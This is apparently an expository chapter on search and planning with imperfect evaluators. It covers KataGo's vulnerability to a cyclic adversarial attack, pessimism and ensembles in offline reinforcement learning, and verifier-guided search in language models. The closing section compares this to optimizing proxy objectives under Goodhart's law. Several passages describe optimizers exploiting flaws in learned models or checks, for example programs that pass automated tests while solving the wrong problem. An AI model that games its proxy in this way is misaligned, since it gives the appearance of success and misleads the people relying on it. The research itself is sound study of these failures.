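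*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the strongest Go programs no longer count as superhuman, since strong human players can beat them. That depends on whether "superhuman" describes typical results or the worst case. There is strong evidence that KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo years ago.

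Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an ordinarily skilled player, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently do much better than the program. KataGo fails badly, because an amateur who took over before the capture could save the ring nearly every time. KataGo is superhuman in average strength, but it still makes some mistakes that a human would avoid.

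In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Pelrine had defeated KataGo years earlier with the cyclic attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to do so.

Shin also received a two-stone handicap in every game, worth about 17 points according to a report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. According to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5.

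KataGo therefore made up about 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third, which suggests that it would have been the favorite on equal terms. According to the reports, Shin protected his initial lead and avoided complicated fights rather than building traps around cyclic groups. The match shows that KataGo's lead over the best human is limited under these time controls, but provides no new evidence about KataGo's worst-case play.

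The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the networks of 2025 and 2026. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers, the type of network that Tseng and colleagues found vulnerable in a smaller program.

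## Ensembles, pessimism and other remedies

Training KataGo on positions from known attacks corrected some of its errors. That remedy works against condition E, and other remedies work against the other four conditions.

| Condition | Remedies |
|---|---|
| A: the evaluator errs | more training data, targets based on real results |
| B: some poor options outscore good ones | lower scores for uncertain options (pessimism) |
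| C: more search reaches more of them | short rollouts, a strong policy prior, a ban on unfamiliar states |
| D: the backup rule passes on inflated scores | averages over several models, worst-case backups |
| E: nothing corrects the scores | new experience, training against adversaries |

Many of these remedies need an estimate of how wrong each score might be. Researchers usually get one by training an ensemble, which is several networks with the same task. Each network starts from different random weights and often trains on a different random sample of the data. The networks learn similar answers where data are plentiful, but training doesn't make their answers match outside the region the data cover, so a large spread is a sign of uncertainty.

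### Lower-bound scores

A pessimistic planner gives each option the score

$$L_i = m_i - k\,s_i$$

where $m_i$ is the average of the ensemble's scores, $s_i$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets the degree of pessimism.

In an earlier example, a program chose between a familiar option worth 1, which it scored exactly, and ten unfamiliar options worth 0 each, whose scores had standard normal errors. It chose wrongly 82% of the time. If the standard deviation of the errors is known and the program subtracts it from each unfamiliar option's score, an unfamiliar option needs an original score above 2 instead of 1 to win, and the chance of a wrong choice falls to 21%. Subtracting two standard deviations cuts the chance to about 1%.

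Pessimism can cause the program to reject good options that are unfamiliar. The table shows the average true value of the program's choice in the original example and in two variations.

| k | All ten worth 0 | True values standard normal | One worth 3, nine worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.13 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.32 |

In the middle case, $k = 1$ leads to the same choices as Bayesian shrinkage, while $k = 2$ is slightly worse than no correction. In the last case, any pessimism makes the choices worse, and at $k = 3$ the program keeps the familiar option 84% of the time.

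Longer searches also weaken a fixed penalty. If all the unfamiliar options are worthless and $k = 2$, the chance of a wrong choice rises from 1% with ten of them to 13% with a hundred and 74% with a thousand. Raising $k$ to 3.3 brings the chance with a thousand back to about 1%, so $k$ needs to grow only slowly with the number of options if the errors are normally distributed.

### The guarantee behind pessimism

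Suppose that the program knows a limit $u_i$ on the error of each score, so that $|S_i - T_i| \leq u_i$, and picks the option $i$ with the highest $S_i - u_i$. Then for every other option $j$,

$$T_i \;\geq\; S_i - u_i \;\geq\; S_j - u_j \;\geq\; T_j - 2u_j$$

The outer steps use the error limits, and the middle step holds because $i$ had the highest lower bound. The choice is therefore almost as good as any option the evaluator scores accurately. The guarantee is weaker for uncertain options. If an option is worth 3 and its error limit is 1, the program's choice might be worth only 1.

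The guarantee requires the limit to hold for every option, including those the search selects because their errors are large. An ensemble's disagreement is only an estimate of the error and can be far too small.

### PETS: averaging over several models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used an ensemble without a penalty. Their algorithm, PETS, controls simulated robots as follows:

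1. The robot acts randomly for one trial, and PETS records what happens.
2. PETS trains five dynamics models, each on a random resample of the data. Each model predicts a probability distribution over next states.
3. At each time step, the cross-entropy method proposes sequences of actions. For each sequence, PETS simulates 20 copies of the current state, divided among the five models.
4. The sequence's score is the average reward over the 20 copies. The cross-entropy method uses these scores to propose better sequences.
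5. The robot takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. After each trial, PETS retrains the models on all the data so far.

Averaging limits the damage from an error in one model. The table compares it with two pessimistic rules, using invented scores for three plans.

| Plan | Scores from five models | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
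| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 24 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

A planner that used only the fifth model would give B a score of 24. Averaging the five models lowers this to 8, which is still higher than A's score, but both pessimistic rules rank A above B. No rule avoids C, because all five models share the same error.

On four tasks, PETS reached the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials. In the half-cheetah task, where a two-legged robot has to run, it needed 125 times less data than PPO. A single model that predicts a distribution generally ranked second, ahead of an ensemble of models that each predict one outcome, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the gain. PETS also keeps collecting data, so when it acts on a model's mistake, the new data can reveal that mistake.

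### MOPO: a penalty on every step

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot discover its mistakes this way. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward at each simulated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ estimates the model's error. MOPO then trains a policy on short rollouts in the model, much as MBPO does.

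The guarantee extends the one for single choices. If $u$ is an upper bound on the error in the predicted next state, and $\lambda$ is large enough to cover the effect of that error on later rewards, then no policy does worse in reality than in the penalized model. The learned policy's return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that policy's total expected penalty. The learned policy should therefore do about as well as the policy that collected the data, because the model is usually accurate in the states the data-collecting policy visits.

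The theory calls for a very large penalty. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 1% in the predicted probabilities cancels almost all the reward for that step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicted for the next state. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. The estimate measures the randomness each model predicts, and Chua and colleagues warn that this can take arbitrary values outside the training data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MOPO-style methods typically use disagreement between the models instead.

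The penalty raised the average score on 12 standard datasets from 23.5 to 36.7, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It helped on all but one dataset, in which half of the data came from an expert controlling a hopping robot. MOPO scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for imitating the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match expert behavior in its data.

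Pessimism can still allow an agent to outperform the data it learned from. In one test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to include jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, more than twice the best recorded episode, and the same method without the penalty scored 2,971. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to learning for real robots.

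### MOReL: a halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead draws a sharp boundary between known and unknown regions. It trains four dynamics models and compares their predictions for each state and action. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the simulated agent enters a halt state and receives a negative reward forever. The planner therefore avoids unknown regions, in line with condition C. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's gradual penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

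With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

where $R$ is the largest reward and $T$ is the time at which the best policy first enters the unknown region. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.90 if this happens after 10 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. Kidambi and colleagues proved that in the worst case, no method that learns from a fixed dataset can do much better.

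Policies trained without the halt state often got worse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that they had begun to exploit the model. Policies trained with it improved almost steadily, and their returns in the model never greatly exceeded their real returns. MOReL's average score on the 12 standard datasets was 64.4, well above MOPO's.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction but gives the halt state a reward of zero. This deters the agent only if it could otherwise expect a positive return.

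### Conservative Q-learning

Pessimism can also be part of a value function's training, without a dynamics model. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the usual training error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

The first part is close to the highest action value in the state, so reducing it lowers the values of high-scoring actions. The second part raises the values of actions in the data. Suppose the earlier robot, whose data include walking but not jumping, has a network that values both actions equally. The extra term lowers the value of jumping and raises that of walking. The usual training error keeps the value of walking near the recorded results, but there are no recorded results for jumping, so its value keeps falling.

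If $\alpha$ is large enough, the average estimated value of the policy's actions is no higher than their true average value, although individual actions that are common in the data may still be overrated. $\alpha$ must be larger when there is less data.

When trained on 1% of an Atari agent's recorded experience, conservative Q-learning scored 61 in *Breakout*, while the better of two other methods scored 11. With 10%, it still did much better than the alternatives in *Breakout*, but slightly worse than the best of them in *Seaquest* and *Asterix*.

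### Planning for the worst model

Worst-case planning looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable plausible model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; V_{\pi,M}$$

*REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) describes a game between an agent and a learned adversary. The agent chooses actions, and the adversary is trained to lower the agent's return by choosing which of three models predicts the next state. If the model is instead picked at random, the method becomes ordinary ensemble training. Foffano reports that the adversarial version produced policies more robust to model errors than policies trained on the assumption that the model was right.

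*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) adds worst-case backups to MCTS. The search counts how often an action leads to each next state. It then considers every probability distribution within a set distance of those frequencies and backs up the lowest expected value. If six of ten simulations lead to a state worth 1 and four to a state worth 0, the average is 0.6. If the search allows 0.2 of the probability to shift, the worst case is 0.4.

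After $n$ simulations, the gap between the root estimate and the worst-case value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in ordinary MCTS. But the worst-case value can be well below the true one.

Dam and colleagues tested the method in Frozen Lake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice. When they planned for a 30% chance of slipping but the real chance was 50%, ordinary search succeeded 7% of the time and the best robust version 20%. When the real chance was also 30%, ordinary search succeeded 10% of the time and the best robust version 35%. The model was correct in that second case, so protection from model error cannot explain the whole advantage. They suggest that robust planning may also lead to more cautious and reliable strategies.

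### Uncertainty inside Monte Carlo tree search

Robust MCTS backs up values pessimistically but still uses an exploration bonus. The combination makes sense because a bad move wastes only computing time in a simulation but can lose the real game.

An ensemble could estimate the network's uncertainty about a position, which, unlike the exploration bonus, does not shrink with more visits. To use this uncertainty, a search would have to back up an error estimate along with each value and subtract part of it from the value before choosing a move.

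Combining the estimates from many leaves is difficult because averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Treating shared errors as independent would shrink the penalty almost to nothing for moves where most leaves have the same error.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Ensemble members can also share errors, because they usually have the same design and learn from the same data. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they disagree by only about a third of their typical error. Suppose that in the example with ten worthless options, the error in the ensemble's average has a standard deviation of 1, but its members disagree by only 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation of disagreement then leaves a 64% chance of a wrong choice, compared with 21% if the disagreement were also 1.

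The flawed ensemble in the drafting study had this problem. Kumar and colleagues found that value estimates were often too high even when they used the lowest estimate from an ensemble. They did not measure how much the members' errors overlapped, so the finding is only indirect evidence that shared errors were the cause.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that common uncertainty penalties identify errors in a dynamics model well. They were worse at measuring distance from the training data, but this is not necessarily a fault, because a model can be accurate in states far from that data.

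### When a perfect model makes things worse

If model errors cause the failures, replacing the learned model with an exact one should help. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made this replacement in MOBILE, a method with an uncertainty penalty, changing nothing else. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include data from an expert.

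| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

An exact model has no model uncertainty, so the penalty is zero. Sims and colleagues point out that other methods that penalize model uncertainty would then become the same algorithm and fail in the same way.

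"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" traces the failure to short rollouts. The rollouts start from recorded states and stop after a fixed number of steps, so the agent can reach some states only on the last step. The values of these "edge-of-reach" states affect the training targets for earlier states, but training never updates them because the agent never acts from those states. If one of these values is too high, the policy learns to head toward that state, and bootstrapping spreads the error.

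Inflated rewards in the learned model could not explain the result. The rewards stayed below 10, but they would have had to be around 100 million to produce the values the network learned. In a simple test environment, correcting the agent's values for edge-of-reach states alone fixed the problem. These states made up only 0.4% of those used in training.

"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" proposes RAVL, which drops the penalty for model uncertainty and uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions. This makes it pessimistic about values instead of dynamics. The paper argues that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because models also tend to disagree more far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are common. However, its benchmarks have very accurate dynamics models, and it suggests that errors in both dynamics and values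 may matter elsewhere.

### The case against conservatism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether penalties are necessary. In their example, the data show that one slot machine pays out half the time but include nothing about a second machine. An agent with a strong enough penalty always plays the first machine. Their agent maximizes its average return over all plausible models and remembers what has happened so far. It briefly tries the second machine and keeps playing it if it pays better.

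Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 dynamics models and uses one for each rollout. The rollout continues, often for hundreds of steps, until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. Long rollouts reduce overestimation because the estimated value at the end is discounted more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that value keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but less than 8% after 256. Janner and colleagues had found that rollouts of a fixed 200 steps did worse than short ones, but NEUBAY stops a rollout early where its models are unreliable.

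Stopping rollouts too early sharply reduced performance. Tightening the limit on disagreement to the 90th percentile in the training data lowered the average score on 12 datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, and the values in the failed runs were far too high. The edge-of-reach analysis predicts this kind of failure, so this result is further evidence that short rollouts need some form of pessimism.

NEUBAY did not beat the best conservative method overall, scoring 80.1 against 83.6. In a set of maze tasks, it scored 28.8 against 64.9. It did best on low-quality data, where better actions are often missing, and set new records on 7 of 33 datasets. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average, while a large one lowered it to 57.4. In one hopper task, however, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY still uses disagreement to limit rollouts, so it drops the remedy for condition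 B but keeps one for condition C.

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which they describe as common practice in this field. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not do this, so the published scores of both conservative and non-conservative methods are probably too favorable.

### Optimism when the agent can learn more

An agent that can safely experiment may do better by adding $k$ standard deviations instead of subtracting them. If an uncertain option turns out to be bad, the agent learns this and stops choosing it.

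Suppose that a program chooses between the familiar option and the ten unfamiliar ones 1,000 times, and that one try reveals an option's value. If the unfamiliar options are all worthless, trying each one once lowers the program's total from 1,000 points to 990. If one is worth 3 points and the rest are worthless, the program can keep choosing that one after the trials and earn 2,973. Trying them all would be a bad idea if one wrong choice could break the robot.

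R-MAX, an early exploration algorithm, divides states into known and unknown, as MOReL does, but it makes the unknown ones attractive so that the agent gathers data there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more recent agent, based on PETS, that begins by seeking out the states where its predictions vary most.

Such an agent has to distinguish a lack of data from real randomness. Chua and colleagues warn that an agent drawn to all unpredictable outcomes may keep returning to a purely random one, from which it can learn nothing more. An ensemble helps because the means its members predict converge as data accumulate, even if the outcome stays random.

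## Language-model search guided by imperfect verifiers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it solves a math problem in a single pass, one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Tree search lets a program try several next steps and continue from the best ones.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe this search as a Markov decision process. A state is the problem plus the partial solution written so far, and an action is the next step, such as a line of algebra. Transitions are exact because taking an action only adds the step to the text. The search samples candidate steps from the language model, which acts as the policy prior. The true value of a state is 1 if some continuation leads to a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A trained model called a verifier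 estimates this value.

Two common verifiers are the process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether each step is correct, and the outcome value model, which predicts the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. They can disagree because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

Many of these programs use beam search. With a beam width of four and eight continuations of each partial solution, the verifier scores 32 candidates at every step, and the program keeps the four with the highest scores. It discards the rest permanently, whereas MCTS can return to a branch it has neglected.

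### No final result and too many moves

Unlike the result of a finished game, a finished solution often can't be checked, so the verifier has to score complete solutions as well as partial ones. Its errors can then go uncorrected to the end, as condition E requires.

The number of possible moves is also far larger. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore group tokens into longer steps and sample only a few steps at each point. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, uses steps of 256 tokens and trees up to about 64 steps deep. Some samples are duplicates. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found searches that explored "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as separate branches.

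*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among its developers' failed attempts. They found that the search space was exponentially larger than in chess and that a good value model was hard to train. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they limited how far the search could expand each node, which could leave the model stuck in a local optimum.

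### An early warning from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had already seen wider searches give worse results. A neural translation model gives each possible translation a probability, and beam search looks for the most probable one. In an English–German test reported in the 2019 survey *Neural Machine Translation*, quality peaked at a beam width of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

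Stahlberg and Byrne studied what happens when the search always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This made exact search possible, though slow. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

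| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model gave an empty translation the highest probability. Long translations are at a disadvantage because their probability is a product of many numbers below 1. If a model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of only 1.2%, so an empty translation with a probability of 2% would rank higher. Beam search avoids this error by accident, because it drops the empty translation early, while at least ten other partial translations are still more probable.

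Requiring a minimum length did not solve the problem, because many translations were then much too short instead of empty. But when Stahlberg and Byrne made each translation as long as the human one, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of sentences, slightly above beam search's 37.0. The harm therefore came from the model's bias toward short translations, which a more thorough search exposed.

### When guided search falls behind repeated sampling

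The simplest alternative to search is repeated sampling, in which a language model independently writes many complete solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared repeated sampling with beam search. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems at five levels of difficulty (MATH), with both outcome value models and PRMs.

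Each method produced between 1 and 32 complete solutions per problem. Beam search generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept, so it used considerably more computation for the same number of solutions. The measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

Search did better than repeated sampling when there were few solutions. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but it was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with an outcome value model fell behind repeated sampling at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

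The next table shows search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left all problems of that level out of training.

| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
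| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search generally fell further behind on harder problems, where it is supposed to help. On unfamiliar problems, its deficit was clearly larger with the outcome value model but only slightly larger with the PRM.

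Guided search fell behind repeated sampling, but it still solved more problems as the number of solutions grew, so this isn't lookahead pathology. Coverage also favors varied solutions, and those in a beam often share their first steps. In a second experiment, which came closer to pathology, Yu and colleagues kept the beam width at 8 and generated more candidates at each step. This did not raise coverage and in some cases lowered it.

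### Tracing the failures

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause of failure at every step of unsuccessful searches in which an outcome value model kept 8 of 64 candidates. They had the language model complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed the failure to the language model if a step produced no valid candidates, and to the verifier if the step produced some but the search kept none of them.

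The verifier caused 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems. Verifier failures were most common at steps with few valid candidates. The labels marking candidates as valid are imperfect, because a completion can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and a few attempts can miss a valid path. In another test, Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 candidates for the first step. More problems then had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only slightly, leveled off or fell.

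They tried two remedies. One was to choose candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, with a temperature setting to control how much the scores matter. The other was to complete each partial solution once and score the result with the verifier. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, in how often the search kept at least one valid candidate.

| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
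|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Score of the completed solution only | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

At temperature 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0, so selection is nearly random. This kept a valid path more often than following the verifier's ranking did, perhaps partly because the top-ranked candidates tend to resemble each other and fail together. Yu and colleagues measured these gains only at the selection steps, so their results do not show how many more problems the remedies would solve.

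### How wide a search can a verifier support?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, extend their earlier analysis of Atari agents to language models. Suppose that one of $n$ candidates is correct and better than the rest by $\Delta$, and that all scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score among the wrong candidates is inflated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. This inflation reaches $\Delta$ when the number of candidates is

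$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is about 8 candidates if $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$ and about 91 if it is three times $\sigma$, so a small improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

They tested two scoring methods, a PRM and perplexity, on 5,975 questions from math, science, medicine and logic. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is under the language model that generated it. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the beam width rose from 1 to 4.

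| Language model | Scored by perplexity | Scored by PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The same search helped with one evaluator and had no effect or did harm with the other, although results varied widely between subjects. The formula does not fully explain the losses, because it assumes that every added candidate is wrong. In the experiment, the same language model generated all the candidates, so the extra ones should have been as good on average as the first, and equal evaluation errors alone should not have made the choice worse. If the losses are real, perplexity must tend to favor worse steps.

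In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy depends on what the verifier predicts and which problems it was trained on. They used a small Qwen model and two verifiers trained on problems from MATH, one that judged whether steps were correct and one that estimated the chance of reaching the right answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | MATH | Science questions | Logic puzzles | Average of five test sets |
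|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 70.6 | 56.0 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Beam search, chance of success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Weighted vote of 25 solutions | 80.5 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Random acceptance of steps | 81.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

Beam search based on step correctness helped on MATH but did worse than a single unguided solution on science questions and logic puzzles. It also showed lookahead pathology, with performance falling as the beam widened beyond about 3 on science questions and 5 on olympiad problems.

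The last method in the table multiplies the two verifiers' estimates, raises the result to the tenth power and accepts a proposed step with that probability. A step with estimates of 0.95 and 0.9 has a 21% chance of acceptance, and one with 0.8 and 0.9 has a 4% chance, so the program does not always take the highest-scoring step. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favoring high scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

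Even on math, search may do little better than using a verifier to rank complete solutions. On 23 sets of math problems, Cinquin and colleagues found that picking the best of eight complete solutions by final PRM score gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for beam search and 71.2% for MCTS, and the searches generated many more tokens. A search that always expanded the highest-scoring partial solution reached 46.0%. At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so selecting by PRM score missed an available correct solution on about 7% of problems. The correlation between PRM scores and correctness was also weaker earlier in a solution, at about 0.5 near the final answer and 0.37 ten steps before that.

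Wang, Song and colleagues found that picking the best of several complete solutions solved 35.2% of MATH problems, while MCTS solved 37.4% but generated 24 times as many tokens. After they merged duplicate steps and made the verifier's scores steadier, partly by averaging several verifiers, MCTS solved 40.0% and that ratio fell to about nine.

A verifier's mistakes also accumulate over a long solution, as Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, emphasize. Their remedy assumes that similar partial solutions share errors. It chooses the set with the highest value of

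$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of each chosen candidate, $K_{ij}$ the similarity between two of them, from 0 to 1, and $B$ the size of the possible error. Suppose two near-identical candidates score 0.9 each, an unrelated one scores 0.7, and $B$ is 0.5. The identical pair has a value of 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, while one of them plus the unrelated candidate has a value of 1.6 − 0.71 = 0.89, so the program keeps the more varied pair. On MATH problems, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.4 points over ordinary PRM-guided beam search.

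All these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Better verifiers may support wider searches. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve verification, and that better verification improves the choice among complete attempts at long tasks.

### When a checker supplies the true result

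The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best when reliable checks are available, such as a proof checker for finished proofs or a test suite for finished programs. In math and programming, studies with MCTS often report gains of 10% to 40% over a single solution, though some of that gain would probably come from repeated sampling alone. Search usually adds little to open-ended writing, where nothing can check the result.

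With an exact checker, extra attempts can make success almost certain. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. If the verifier instead accepts every correct solution but also 2% of wrong ones, only about a third of the solutions it accepts are correct, however many attempts the program makes.

Exact checks also affect the choice of backup rule. Wei and colleagues recommend backing up the maximum value for programming, where passing the tests is strong evidence of success, and the average value for math searches with noisier scores.

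A check at the end cannot recover a good partial solution that a verifier has already discarded. Yu and colleagues point out that with an exact checker, coverage equals accuracy, because the checker will find any correct solution among the samples. This makes their results more relevant to theorem proving and programming, although they tested neither field. There, a search guided by a poor verifier could solve fewer problems than repeated sampling, even if both use the same exact checker at the end.

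Checking intermediate steps can remove some errors earlier. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a search in which a symbolic checker rejects invalid steps before a PRM scores the rest. If 30% of steps are invalid, the PRM has 30% fewer to score, which leaves compute for a wider search. The PRM can still overrate the valid steps.

Automatic checks can also be inexact. *StarOR* (2026) uses tree search to write programs for optimization problems. It has no correct answers to check against during the search, so it rewards programs that run without errors, agree with other attempts and pass artificial test cases. A program can do all this and still solve the wrong problem, so a longer search could find programs that score well only because of gaps in the checks.

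## How far the comparison with optimizing a proxy objective holds

AI developers face a problem that resembles search with a flawed evaluator. They cannot write down everything people want, so they train a system to maximize a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as the number of tests a program passes or the rating people give an answer. The comparison rests on three premises:

1. A proxy objective is related to what people want as a learned evaluator is related to winning.
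2. Search puts optimization pressure on the evaluator, as training puts it on the proxy.
3. More pressure widens the gap between the score and the true value.

Even if all three hold, more optimization may not make things worse. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, going from ten options to a thousand doubled both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen option.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

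In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each has at least a rough counterpart in game search and planning.

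| Type | What goes wrong | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
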